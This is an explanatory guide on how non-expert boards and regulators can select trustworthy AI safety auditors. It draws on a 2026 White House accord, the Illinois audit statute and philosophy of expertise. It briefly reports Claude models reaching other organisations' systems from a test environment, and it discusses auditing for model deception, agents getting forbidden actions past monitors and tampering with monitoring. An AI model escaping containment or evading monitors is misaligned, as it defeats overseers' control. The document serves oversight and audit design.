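# How Non-Expert Boards and Regulators Can Choose Trustworthy AI Safety Auditors

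## The choice, and who has to make it now

An AI safety auditor is an outside person or organisation that examines an AI developer's systems and practices for serious risks and reports the findings to others. The people who choose auditors are mostly company directors or public officials with no training in how AI models work. A non-expert chooser is a board, regulator or other body that must select an auditor, or rely on one that somebody else selected, without being able to check the technical work.

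Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (the parent of the AI developer xAI) have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Illinois law will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028.

### The White House accord

The promise to hire auditors dates from 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord followed a run of security incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and that Meta and OpenAI had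 disclosed incidents of their own.

The text is about a page long and calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outsider then checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

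All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". In the closing lines, which appear in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories allow that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

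The accord does not define an auditor. Its clause on outside assessment uses the word "independent" twice without giving a test for it. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the clause.

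The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the board committee's meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

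The order of these dates creates two difficulties for a board. First, the auditor has to say whether controls work as intended, but the minimum standards for those controls may arrive a month after the auditor starts. Second, the company can sign the auditor's contract before the committee that will oversee the auditor has met. The accord gives that committee the right to oversee the auditor and receive reports, but not the right to choose the auditor. Unless directors step in during December, management may well choose for them.

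Even the external auditor's job has changed slightly. In September, it was to assess whether controls operate as intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a December White House statement about hiring an auditor to "monitor model safety". A company's controls could work exactly as designed and its model could still be unsafe. Before comparing candidates, the board has to decide whether the auditor will assess the controls or the safety of the model.

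### The Illinois statute

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every "large frontier developer" to hire a third party each year to perform an independent audit. The term covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York do not require an audit. Their laws make large developers describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate.

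The Illinois auditor examines compliance with one section of the Act, Section 10. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report with each new model. It sets no level of danger above which the developer must hold a model back, so a company with a thin framework could pass by following it. But Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who takes that ban seriously has to check whether the company's statements about its models are true, and cannot do that by reviewing documents alone.

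The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* shortens this to demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, but the statute is looser because it lets a firm contract with outside experts, provided it has experience of doing so. Section 10 names no body to approve auditors or decide whether they have demonstrated competence, so in the first instance the developer decides.

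Two further rules deal with money. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the result.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may in turn impose security rules, such as review on its own premises and limits on taking notes or copies. The auditor's report must then contain:

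- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for doing better;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given named senior people the power to run them;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
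- the method of the audit and the nature of the information behind it;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency (the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security). The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit. Section 10 entitles the two offices only to the redacted copy, but the Illinois General Assembly evidently foresaw that officials might sometimes hold a full one, because the Act exempts full copies from freedom-of-information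 requests.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, sets the conditions under which the auditor reads documents, and edits the public version of the auditor's report. The emergency management agency and the attorney general have no part in the selection. They are non-expert choosers in the weaker sense, because they must decide how far to rely on a report that may be missing pages and was written by someone they did not pick. The items on method, staff and conflicts are the most useful to them, since an official can use these to learn who did the work and what they examined without being able to repeat it.

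### Who is available

Neither the accord nor the Act restricts auditors to one profession, and the candidates come from trades that have had little contact with one another. The best-known research evaluators are METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own and how well developers' safeguards contain them, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Candidates also include security testers, who break into clients' systems for a fee, and accounting and compliance firms, which check controls against a written standard. Several governments run institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The descriptions below cover the typical case, and individual organisations differ.

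| Kind of candidate | Usually knows | Usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research evaluators, many of them non-profit | How to probe a model for dangerous abilities and for deception | Large staffs, and practice in auditing a whole company's records and controls |
| Security testers | How attackers get in, and how the software around a model fails | Methods for judging what a model may do unprompted |
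| Accounting and compliance firms | How to sample evidence, test whether a control really operated and write a report for outsiders | First-hand knowledge of how models behave |
| Government institutes | Model testing, sometimes with access to secret knowledge of weapons and attacks | Availability for hire, and often the freedom to publish what they find |

Desai's main distinction is between technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, and assurance professionals, who understand governance, controls and evidence. Desai considers both necessary and says neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. That seems right, and it fits the two legal texts. Someone trained to sample logs should check whether a control operated every day last quarter, but someone who has watched models try to get round controls should judge whether it would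 have caught such an attempt.

Some sellers have begun to combine the two. Desai points to a joint offering from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC. It pairs a standard examination of a firm's information controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The Illinois wording on contracting for expertise also allows an accounting firm to lead the audit and bring in outside technical staff. A board that considers such an arrangement is choosing two parties, and the more familiar one may not do the difficult part. Before it signs, the board should ask for the names of the people who will test the model, since the Illinois report will list them only after the audit is over.

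### Why an audit is hard to buy well

People can usually tell whether a service was good after they buy it. They can see whether a new roof leaks, and they can stop going to a restaurant that disappoints them. Economists use the term *credence good*, which Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, for something whose quality the buyer can't easily judge even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, and so is medical treatment, because a patient who recovers might have recovered without it.

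A safety audit is an extreme case because the buyer can check a report of a serious fault much more easily than a report that finds none. A material fault is a weakness or false safety claim serious enough that the reader of the audit would act differently on learning of it, and a clean report is one that records no material fault. A report may be clean because there was nothing to find, because the auditor missed the fault, or because the auditor found it and left it out, and the buyer can't tell which from reading it. When a report does name a fault, the developer's own engineers can look for it.

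Waiting for an incident to reveal a poor auditor does not help much either. Suppose an auditor overlooks a fault that has a 5% chance each year of causing a noticeable incident. The chance that five years pass without one is about 77% (0.95⁵). The board would most likely see five clean reports and no incidents, and would have every reason to renew the contract. These figures are invented, but serious failures are rare in any one company, so a board learns slowly from experience. For the gravest risks, waiting is also unacceptable, because the board would discover the auditor's mistake only through the catastrophe the audit was meant to prevent.

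The company that buys an audit may not be the one that suffers if the audit is bad. A developer that wants to release a model on schedule can be content with an auditor who finds little, while customers, the public and the Illinois officials bear the consequences. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report. Customers then mistake the report, which may be accurate in every sentence, for an endorsement of the whole system.

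### Competence and independence

A buyer that cannot observe the quality of an audit needs at least a clear definition of quality. The problem arose first in accounting. Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the market's assessment of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The definition refers to the market's assessment because outsiders can only estimate that probability.

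The definition has two parts, and they carry over to AI with little change. Competence is the auditor's chance of finding a material fault that is there. Independence is the auditor's readiness to report a fault it has found, whatever the audited company would prefer. For a fault that exists,

*chance that the reader hears of it = competence × independence*

where the second number is the chance of reporting the fault once the auditor has found it.

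Suppose 100 developers each have one material fault. An auditor with highly skilled staff who can't risk losing clients might score 0.9 for competence and 0.2 for independence, so it would find 90 of the faults but report only 18. A scrupulous auditor that lacks expertise, with competence of 0.2 and independence of 0.9, would find only 20 faults and report 18 of them. Either auditor would give clean reports to 82 developers with material faults.

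Boards therefore should not compare bidders by adding up points on a scorecard, as they like to do. The first auditor averages 0.55 over the two qualities. A less competent but more independent candidate, with 0.55 on both, has the same average but would report more faults, about 30 of the 100. Improving the weaker quality also helps more than improving the stronger one. Raising the first auditor's competence from 0.9 to 1.0 would add two reported faults, while raising its independence from 0.2 to 0.3 would add nine.

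Both numbers can change from one audit to the next, even for the same auditor. DeAngelo tied the chance of discovery to the auditor's technical ability and to the procedures and extent of sampling in the particular audit. In an AI audit, a short timetable, a narrow scope or a rule against taking notes would also lower it, so the same team may have a competence of 0.8 at one company and 0.3 at the next. Independence varies too, and is probably lowest when a finding would hurt the client most. An auditor may readily report ten missing signatures but hesitate over the one finding that would delay a major release. A board that finds many small criticisms in a candidate's old reports therefore learns something about the auditor's diligence, but less about whether it would report a fault that cost the client money.

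## What a non-expert can judge about an expert

A board comparing auditors on competence and independence has to estimate both from the outside. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. A non-doctor could ask them medical questions, but only a doctor would know which answers were right.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985, 1991) accepted that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts, but called their reliance "blind" because they lack the expert's reasons for the conclusion. For example, a director who trusts an audit report has usually not seen the test data and could not interpret it.

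Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a more hopeful answer, and most later work on the question starts from it. Goldman's central case is the novice/two-expert problem, in which two apparent experts disagree and a layperson needs a good reason to trust one over the other. The layperson has no time to become an expert and no opinions on the subject worth using. Goldman agrees that such a person lacks the experts' reasons, but points out that a layperson can still have reasons to think one expert is better placed to know. Jurors, for example, did not see the crime, but they can learn whether each eyewitness was really there and had good eyesight.

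A board may have to choose between bidders who disagree about what an audit requires. One might say that four weeks of reading documents and logs is enough, while another says that an audit is worthless without direct tests of the model. The directors do not know enough about models to work out the answer themselves.

### Esoteric and exoteric claims

Goldman calls an expert's statement exoteric if a layperson can check whether it is true, and esoteric if not. Suppose an auditor writes, "The model showed no sign of recognising the test, so it should behave the same way in normal use." This statement is esoteric, because a director can understand every word of it and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Suppose the auditor also writes, "We tested the version that the company released on 2 April." This one is exoteric, because anyone can compare the version number in the test log with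 the one in the release notice.

Exoteric claims, those a non-expert can verify, are worth checking even when they are dull. An auditor who gets the version number of the audited system wrong has probably been careless elsewhere too, but a correct number shows little, since a weak auditor can copy it as well as a strong one.

A claim can also change from esoteric, meaning only experts can check it, to exoteric, meaning anyone can. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer can tell whether the prediction is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. AI incidents have a similar effect. It takes an expert to check the claim that a test environment has no route to the internet, but if a model gets out through one and newspapers report it, any reader can tell that the claim was false.

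A clean report, unlike an eclipse prediction, has no day on which everyone can see that it was right.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson might use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals by people who can judge experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### The experts' arguments

A board can ask two candidates to criticise each other's proposals. The directors will seldom follow the arguments well enough to accept a conclusion on its merits, but Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth replies as a sign, but a much weaker one, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

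Fluency is weak evidence that an auditor is good because people can acquire it without being right. Consultants who pitch often get better at it, while an honest specialist may hesitate because the true answer has exceptions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80% of good auditors and 70% of poor ones interview well. If good and poor candidates are equally common, a good interview raises the chance that a candidate is good from 50% to only 53%. The gain will be small whenever poor auditors interview nearly as well as good ones.

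Another paper by Grundmann, *Experts*, describes a German television talk show from January 2019 in which two professors debated whether low levels of nitrogen oxides harm health. German cities were discussing bans on diesel cars at the time. One professor, a chest specialist who ran a hospital, was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side. The other, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. The debate left viewers confused, and the chest specialist came across as slightly more convincing. But viewers could have learned from a quick look at Wikipedia that the epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides and had most of the field in agreement, while the chest specialist had never researched them.

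Directors can learn more from an argument if they ignore its style and check whether each reply answers the objection. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, uses the term "dialogic irrationality" for repeating a claim after it has been publicly refuted, without responding to the refutation. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person says again that there are none. A listener who knows no biology can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

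A board can best apply this test in writing, by sending each candidate the other's objections and comparing the answers. The test will catch only careless candidates. Anderson points out that if the evolution denier had called two of the fossils reptiles, the reply would have had the right form but still been false.

### Agreement by further experts

A director can ask how many other specialists support a candidate's method or conclusions, but the count misleads when those specialists did not reach their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from a hundred followers. Another specialist's agreement adds evidence only if that specialist would have been more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. If five evaluators all call a model safe after running the same public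 set of test questions, their agreement may be little better evidence than one evaluator's opinion.

Grundmann considers agreement among the relevant experts the best general sign of truth, but notes that laypeople can't start there, because they must already know who the experts are to count them. Anderson suggests looking for surveys of the research literature, surveys of experts and joint statements by leading scientific bodies, and suspending judgement until there is a consensus. That is sensible advice for citizens, but a company that has promised to hire an auditor by 31 December cannot wait for the field to agree.

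### Appraisals and credentials

References, prizes, degrees and job titles record the opinion of somebody who was in a position to judge. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which teachers certify students who have mastered the methods and facts that the teachers consider basic. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the judgement of the people who award it.

Anderson ranks testimony by the speaker's expertise. Laypeople rank lowest, followed by people with a first degree in science, scientists from other fields, and people trained in the field itself. Above them are scientists who actively publish in the field, then those whose findings other specialists build on, and finally the field's leaders. Anderson would increase the weight given to testimony steeply over these last three levels. A director could place most individual scientists in this ranking after an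 hour of searching.

It is easy, though, to mistake expertise in one field for expertise in another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources. In the same survey, 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. These results are a good reason not to assume that a famous machine-learning professor has studied AI safety. They do not measure who can find faults, since a good security tester may never have needed either term.

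An expert can also have credentials in the right field but little experience relevant to auditing. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) qualified with at least two years' work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications. That standard is reasonable for a study of which risks matter most, but someone could meet it without ever testing a model or examining a company's controls. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known, only 9 worked at a frontier AI company, so probably few of them had regular access to the systems an auditor would examine.

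### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to sponsor work on the more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that anyone lied. But even a reader who knows only who paid for a report has some evidence of how far to trust a favourable conclusion.

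Of the five sources of evidence, an auditor's interests are probably the easiest for a board to investigate. The company's lawyers know how to look for contracts, shareholdings and past clients. Their findings help the board judge the auditor's independence but hardly help it judge competence, because, as Grundmann notes, many honest and impartial people are not experts.

A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot. Goldman gives the example of researchers who compete for funds and get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders. Asking more members of the same field will not reveal this. An AI evaluator that depends on donors worried about catastrophe might lean towards finding danger, and a firm that relies on repeat business from developers might lean the other way. A board can list such pressures, but it can't tell from the list how far they have distorted a particular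 finding.

### Past record

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best of the five sources of evidence. Someone who keeps making claims that laypeople can't check at the time, and keeps turning out to be right, must know something laypeople don't. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine out of thousands that cures the patient. A board can ask each candidate which faults it reported in earlier audits, then ask the developers it audited whether their engineers confirmed them.

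Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, uses a car mechanic to show the limits of judging experts by their results. If the new brake pads work, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the car needed them. To find that out, the owner would have to compare many drivers and many mechanics. An auditor's record of confirmed faults is similarly incomplete because it leaves out the faults the auditor missed. The record also depends on the clients. An auditor who found ten faults at a careless start-up may be no better than one who found two at a well-run company.

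### Signs of honesty and accountability

Anderson adds experts' conduct to Goldman's list. She considers experts trustworthy if they know their subject, report honestly what they believe, and answer to others who know the subject. Laypeople can often see whether an expert avoids criticism, even when they cannot judge the expert's work. Four of Anderson's warning signs apply readily to auditors.

| Warning sign | What a director could look for | How it misleads |
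| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to share data or methods | Whether the auditor publishes its methods, or will show them to a rival in confidence | A client's secrecy terms may forbid it |
| Repeating a refuted claim | Published criticisms of the auditor's work, and its replies | A reply can address the point and still be wrong |
| Selecting evidence to mislead | Whether a report's summary leaves out limits that the full text admits | The full text may leave them out as well |
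| Misrepresenting critics | Whether a critic accepts the auditor's account of the criticism | Some critics will never accept any account |

Anderson argues that anyone with a high-school education and internet access can apply such criteria, and tests this on climate change. Starting from Wikipedia, a reader soon reaches a survey of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans still doubted the consensus, which Anderson attributes to partisan media and social circles rather than lack of ability. Climate science is easier to check than many fields because it has a large literature and official reports that summarise it. A director who searches for a small AI evaluator may find little beyond the evaluator's own website.

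### People who can talk the subject without doing it

A board could also take advice from someone who knows the field's language and people but does not do the work. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) use "interactional expertise" to mean command of a subject gained by talking with specialists, without full practical immersion in their work. They say peer reviewers, review committees and specialist journalists depend on it.

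The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists studying gravitational waves, but he could neither do their calculations nor help build their instruments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers without names and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the real physicist.

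This should encourage a board that wants a well-informed adviser, but it is also a reason to worry about relying on interviews, because a candidate with the same ability could impress a panel of specialists without being able to test a model.

Collins later ran a larger version with eight new questions and several groups of people answering and marking. Each answer earned between one and four points, so the maximum score was 32. The table gives each group's average score and treats Collins as a group of one.

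| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other specialties | Marked by two social scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The specialists clearly separated people who knew the field from people who did not. The social scientists gave everyone about the same score. The physicists from other specialties did only slightly better, and one of the two marked almost at random. With so few markers, small differences are not meaningful, but the pattern suggests that a scientist from a neighbouring field may be a poor judge of AI auditors.

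Interactional expertise also goes out of date. Collins once thought physicists were wrong about why they would build a detector underground. But the field had changed its view of the main reason over the previous ten years, after Collins had stopped spending so much time with its members. An adviser who left AI safety work a year or two ago could make the same kind of mistake, probably sooner, because AI changes faster.

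### How judges used a checklist

Little research directly examines how laypeople choose experts. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, say that no systematic empirical account exists, so they turn to Hugo Mercier's review of evidence on how people assess messages in general. People consider a source's past performance, incentives and access to information, as well as what the majority thinks, much as Goldman would advise. They are also readier to accept messages that fit what they already believe. A director who thinks the company's models are harmless may therefore trust a reassuring auditor too easily.

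American judges offer a closer comparison, because they have to decide which scientific experts a jury may hear. From 1923 the leading test was whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess for themselves whether the method was scientifically valid. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the technique gives wrong results, and whether experts in the field accept it. Many state courts adopted the same approach.

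*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges, with a response rate of 71% for the main telephone interview. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory, and only 4% clearly understood error rate. The judges disagreed about which criteria mattered most, but tended to give the most weight to general acceptance, which they could apply by asking what other experts thought.

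The new test seems to have made judges stricter. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* reports Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's study of published court opinions. In the four years before *Daubert*, the chance that the reliability of an expert's evidence would come up was between 68% and 71%. In the four years after, it was between 76% and 89%. Judges also became more likely to find the evidence unreliable. We can't tell from these figures whether the test made judges right more often, because we don't know which experts really were unreliable.

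The survey is 25 years old and tested whether judges could explain the criteria, not whether they ruled correctly. Even so, it suggests that giving directors a similar list may not be enough. A director may ask an auditor for its error rate, hear "2%", and not realise that this is only the rate of false alarms and that the auditor doesn't know how many faults it misses.

### How far AI safety is a cognitive island

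In some fields, outsiders can see who is good. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, gives the example of axe-throwing, where anyone can test a supposed expert by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. Outsiders can't judge an aeronautical engineer's equations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them reason to trust the profession and its licences. Other fields have no such test but are connected to fields that do. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors work.

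A cognitive island is a field where only experts can recognise other experts, because it has no test that outsiders can read and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. In such a field, Nguyen warns, people with mistaken views can pick advisers who share them, become more mistaken on their advice, and then choose even worse advisers. This can happen even to people who are diligent and honest.

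Non-experts can directly check only some of the claims that AI safety experts make. When a security tester claims to be able to break into a company's systems, the board can ask for a demonstration. An evaluator who says that a model can do something dangerous can usually show it doing so, or doing a harmless version of the same task. Claims that something will not happen are much harder to test. No demonstration can show a director that a model will never deceive its users, or that it would behave as well outside the test as it did during it.

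Links to other fields help only a little. Outsiders can see that machine learning works, but that is evidence that developers can build capable models, which they could do even with poor safety auditors. Nguyen calls a field where outside tests exist but are obscure a "cognitive swamp", and high finance before the mortgage crash may have been one. AI auditing fits this description fairly well, which suggests that a board should ask candidates for evidence on the parts of the job they can demonstrate.

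### The sceptical argument and a reply

Levy thinks Goldman's whole project fails because, although the criteria are good, laypeople lack the expertise to use them well. A listener must understand the subject to tell whether an expert won an argument on substance or on style. The listener must also know how much people in that field ought to rely on one another to tell whether their agreement is independent, since all scientists rely on colleagues to some extent and the acceptable amount varies between fields.

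The remaining criteria are no more helpful. In a lasting dispute, both sides usually have people with excellent credentials, accuse each other of being motivated by money, and disagree about track records. Levy compares a layperson who tries to settle such matters to a scientist who makes claims about someone else's field. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing and consider its results unreliable, and the layperson has even less basis for judgment than the scientist.

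According to Levy, these criteria extend trust that people already have, though Levy does not deny that people sometimes gain knowledge by using them. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who trusts a rival institution will trust that institution's experts by the same reasoning. So a board that starts with bad advisers can carefully check credentials, conflicts and references and still choose a bad auditor.

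The results from Collins's markers and from the judges are roughly what Levy would expect. But Levy's main examples are public controversies, such as climate change and Covid, in which laypeople can only listen to what each side says. Goldman notes that jurors can't gather the experts' track records either. Before signing a contract, however, a board can refuse to hire anyone who will not take a test and can require candidates to put predictions in writing before the answers are known.

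Institutions can turn esoteric questions, which only experts can answer, into exoteric ones, which non-experts can answer too. For example, a specialist could plant ten faults in a test system and seal a list of them in an envelope. After the auditor examines the system and hands in a report, a director opens the envelope and counts how many of the ten faults appear in the report. The director can do most of this comparison without knowing how to judge whether a piece of code is dangerous.

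This leaves the board with less to take on trust, though Levy could object that the board must still trust the specialist. The board no longer has to believe that the auditor is competent in general, only that the specialist chose realistic faults and kept them secret, and it can pay a second specialist to check the choice. Levy's conclusion is compatible with such arrangements. When trade grew beyond people who knew each other, societies developed regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges to replace buyers' personal knowledge of sellers. Levy calls for similar institutions to make the outward signs of expertise match real reliability.

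Grundmann gives institutions an even larger role, arguing that laypeople should trust science to select competent people unless they learn that it has stopped working properly, for example because it shuts out dissent or tolerates fraud. AI auditing has no selection process that has earned this kind of trust. Neither the White House accord nor the audit section of the Illinois Act names anyone to approve auditors, so for now boards have to arrange much of the testing themselves.

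A board will be unable to check the answers to some questions, because nobody can stage the conditions that would settle them. For such cases, Goldman suggests starting with experts whose ability laypeople have been able to verify, and asking them about the others. A board could take the auditors that did best on the planted faults and ask them which other experts they trust on deception. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would come from auditors who had shown they could find faults.

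## Settling what the auditor must be able to find

A board cannot test candidates until it knows what they should be able to find, because an auditor who is good at finding one kind of fault may be bad at finding another. For example, a biologist who can tell whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus may have no idea whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers.

Suppose an auditor scores 0.8 for competence at finding dangerous abilities and 0.1 at finding security holes. A board that saw only the average, 0.45, would not know that its servers had barely been checked.

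### From claims to faults

Directors can draft the list of faults themselves, because developers' published frameworks and model reports are in plain language. A fault is anything that would make a claim in these documents false or misleading. For example, a company may claim that it tests whether each model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. That claim would be misleading if the model could carry out attacks that the tests missed, and false if the company released a model before finishing the tests. An auditor has to get the model to hack as well as it can to find the first fault, and compare the dates in the test log with the release date to find the second.

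The board can then write each fault as a task, such as "If staff can release a model without the required sign-off, the auditor will find out." For each task, a candidate should be able to name a method and the person who would use it.

| Possible fault | How an auditor could find it | Who has the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has a dangerous capability that the company missed | Test a version without safeguards, using new questions and trying hard to get its best performance | Model evaluators, with a specialist in the danger concerned |
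| The safeguards are weak | Attack them as a determined criminal would | Red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses |
| Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Try to reach the weights, and check whether the logs would reveal a theft | Penetration testers and information-security auditors |
| The company does not keep its commitments | Compare published policy with release records, logs and interviews | Auditors of controls and evidence |
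| The company's own AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed | Study past incidents, and try to get forbidden actions past the monitors | Researchers in AI alignment and control |

The last row follows METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which covers harm that a developer's agents could do inside the company. Directors might easily leave this risk out because customers don't see those agents.

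*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers four headings for checking a draft: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The board can also ask each candidate what is missing from the draft. Candidates will tend to suggest faults they know how to find, so a suggestion that would bring work to someone else deserves extra attention.

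### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The work an assessor must do to find a given fault can depend on how far the board wants the assessor to rely on the company's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, divides outside assessment into three functions.

Suppose a developer asks a model 200 questions about laboratory work and concludes that it cannot help make a biological weapon. An assessor hired for *confirmation* examines that conclusion, which can mean rerunning the questions, checking that they measure practical skill rather than textbook knowledge, or judging whether the results support the safety claim. An assessor hired for *robustness* uses different methods, such as new tests or attacks on the safeguards. An assessor hired for *supplementation* adds to the developer's staff, for example by designing the test because the company has no suitable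 biologist.

Confirmation can leave dangers undetected. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing methods cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests, and that reviewing documents shows how safeguards should work rather than how they perform. Repeating the tests catches some mistakes, but it won't reveal a danger that the 200 questions miss. The forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds, but a board usually knows how far away a model is only from the developer's tests, the same tests it wants checked.

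Supplementation can be valuable, but it isn't an audit. An assessor who designed the company's test should not be the one to tell the board it was good.

These functions help clarify the ambiguity in the White House accord. An auditor could check that controls "are operating as intended" mostly through confirmation, but anyone hired to "monitor model safety" would also need to do robustness work.

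### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An auditor with *black-box* access can only send the model questions and read the output. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and *grey-box* access lies in between. The last column gives the forecasts Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

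| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Feasible when? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
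| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, removable safeguards, samples of logs, decision and incident records, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
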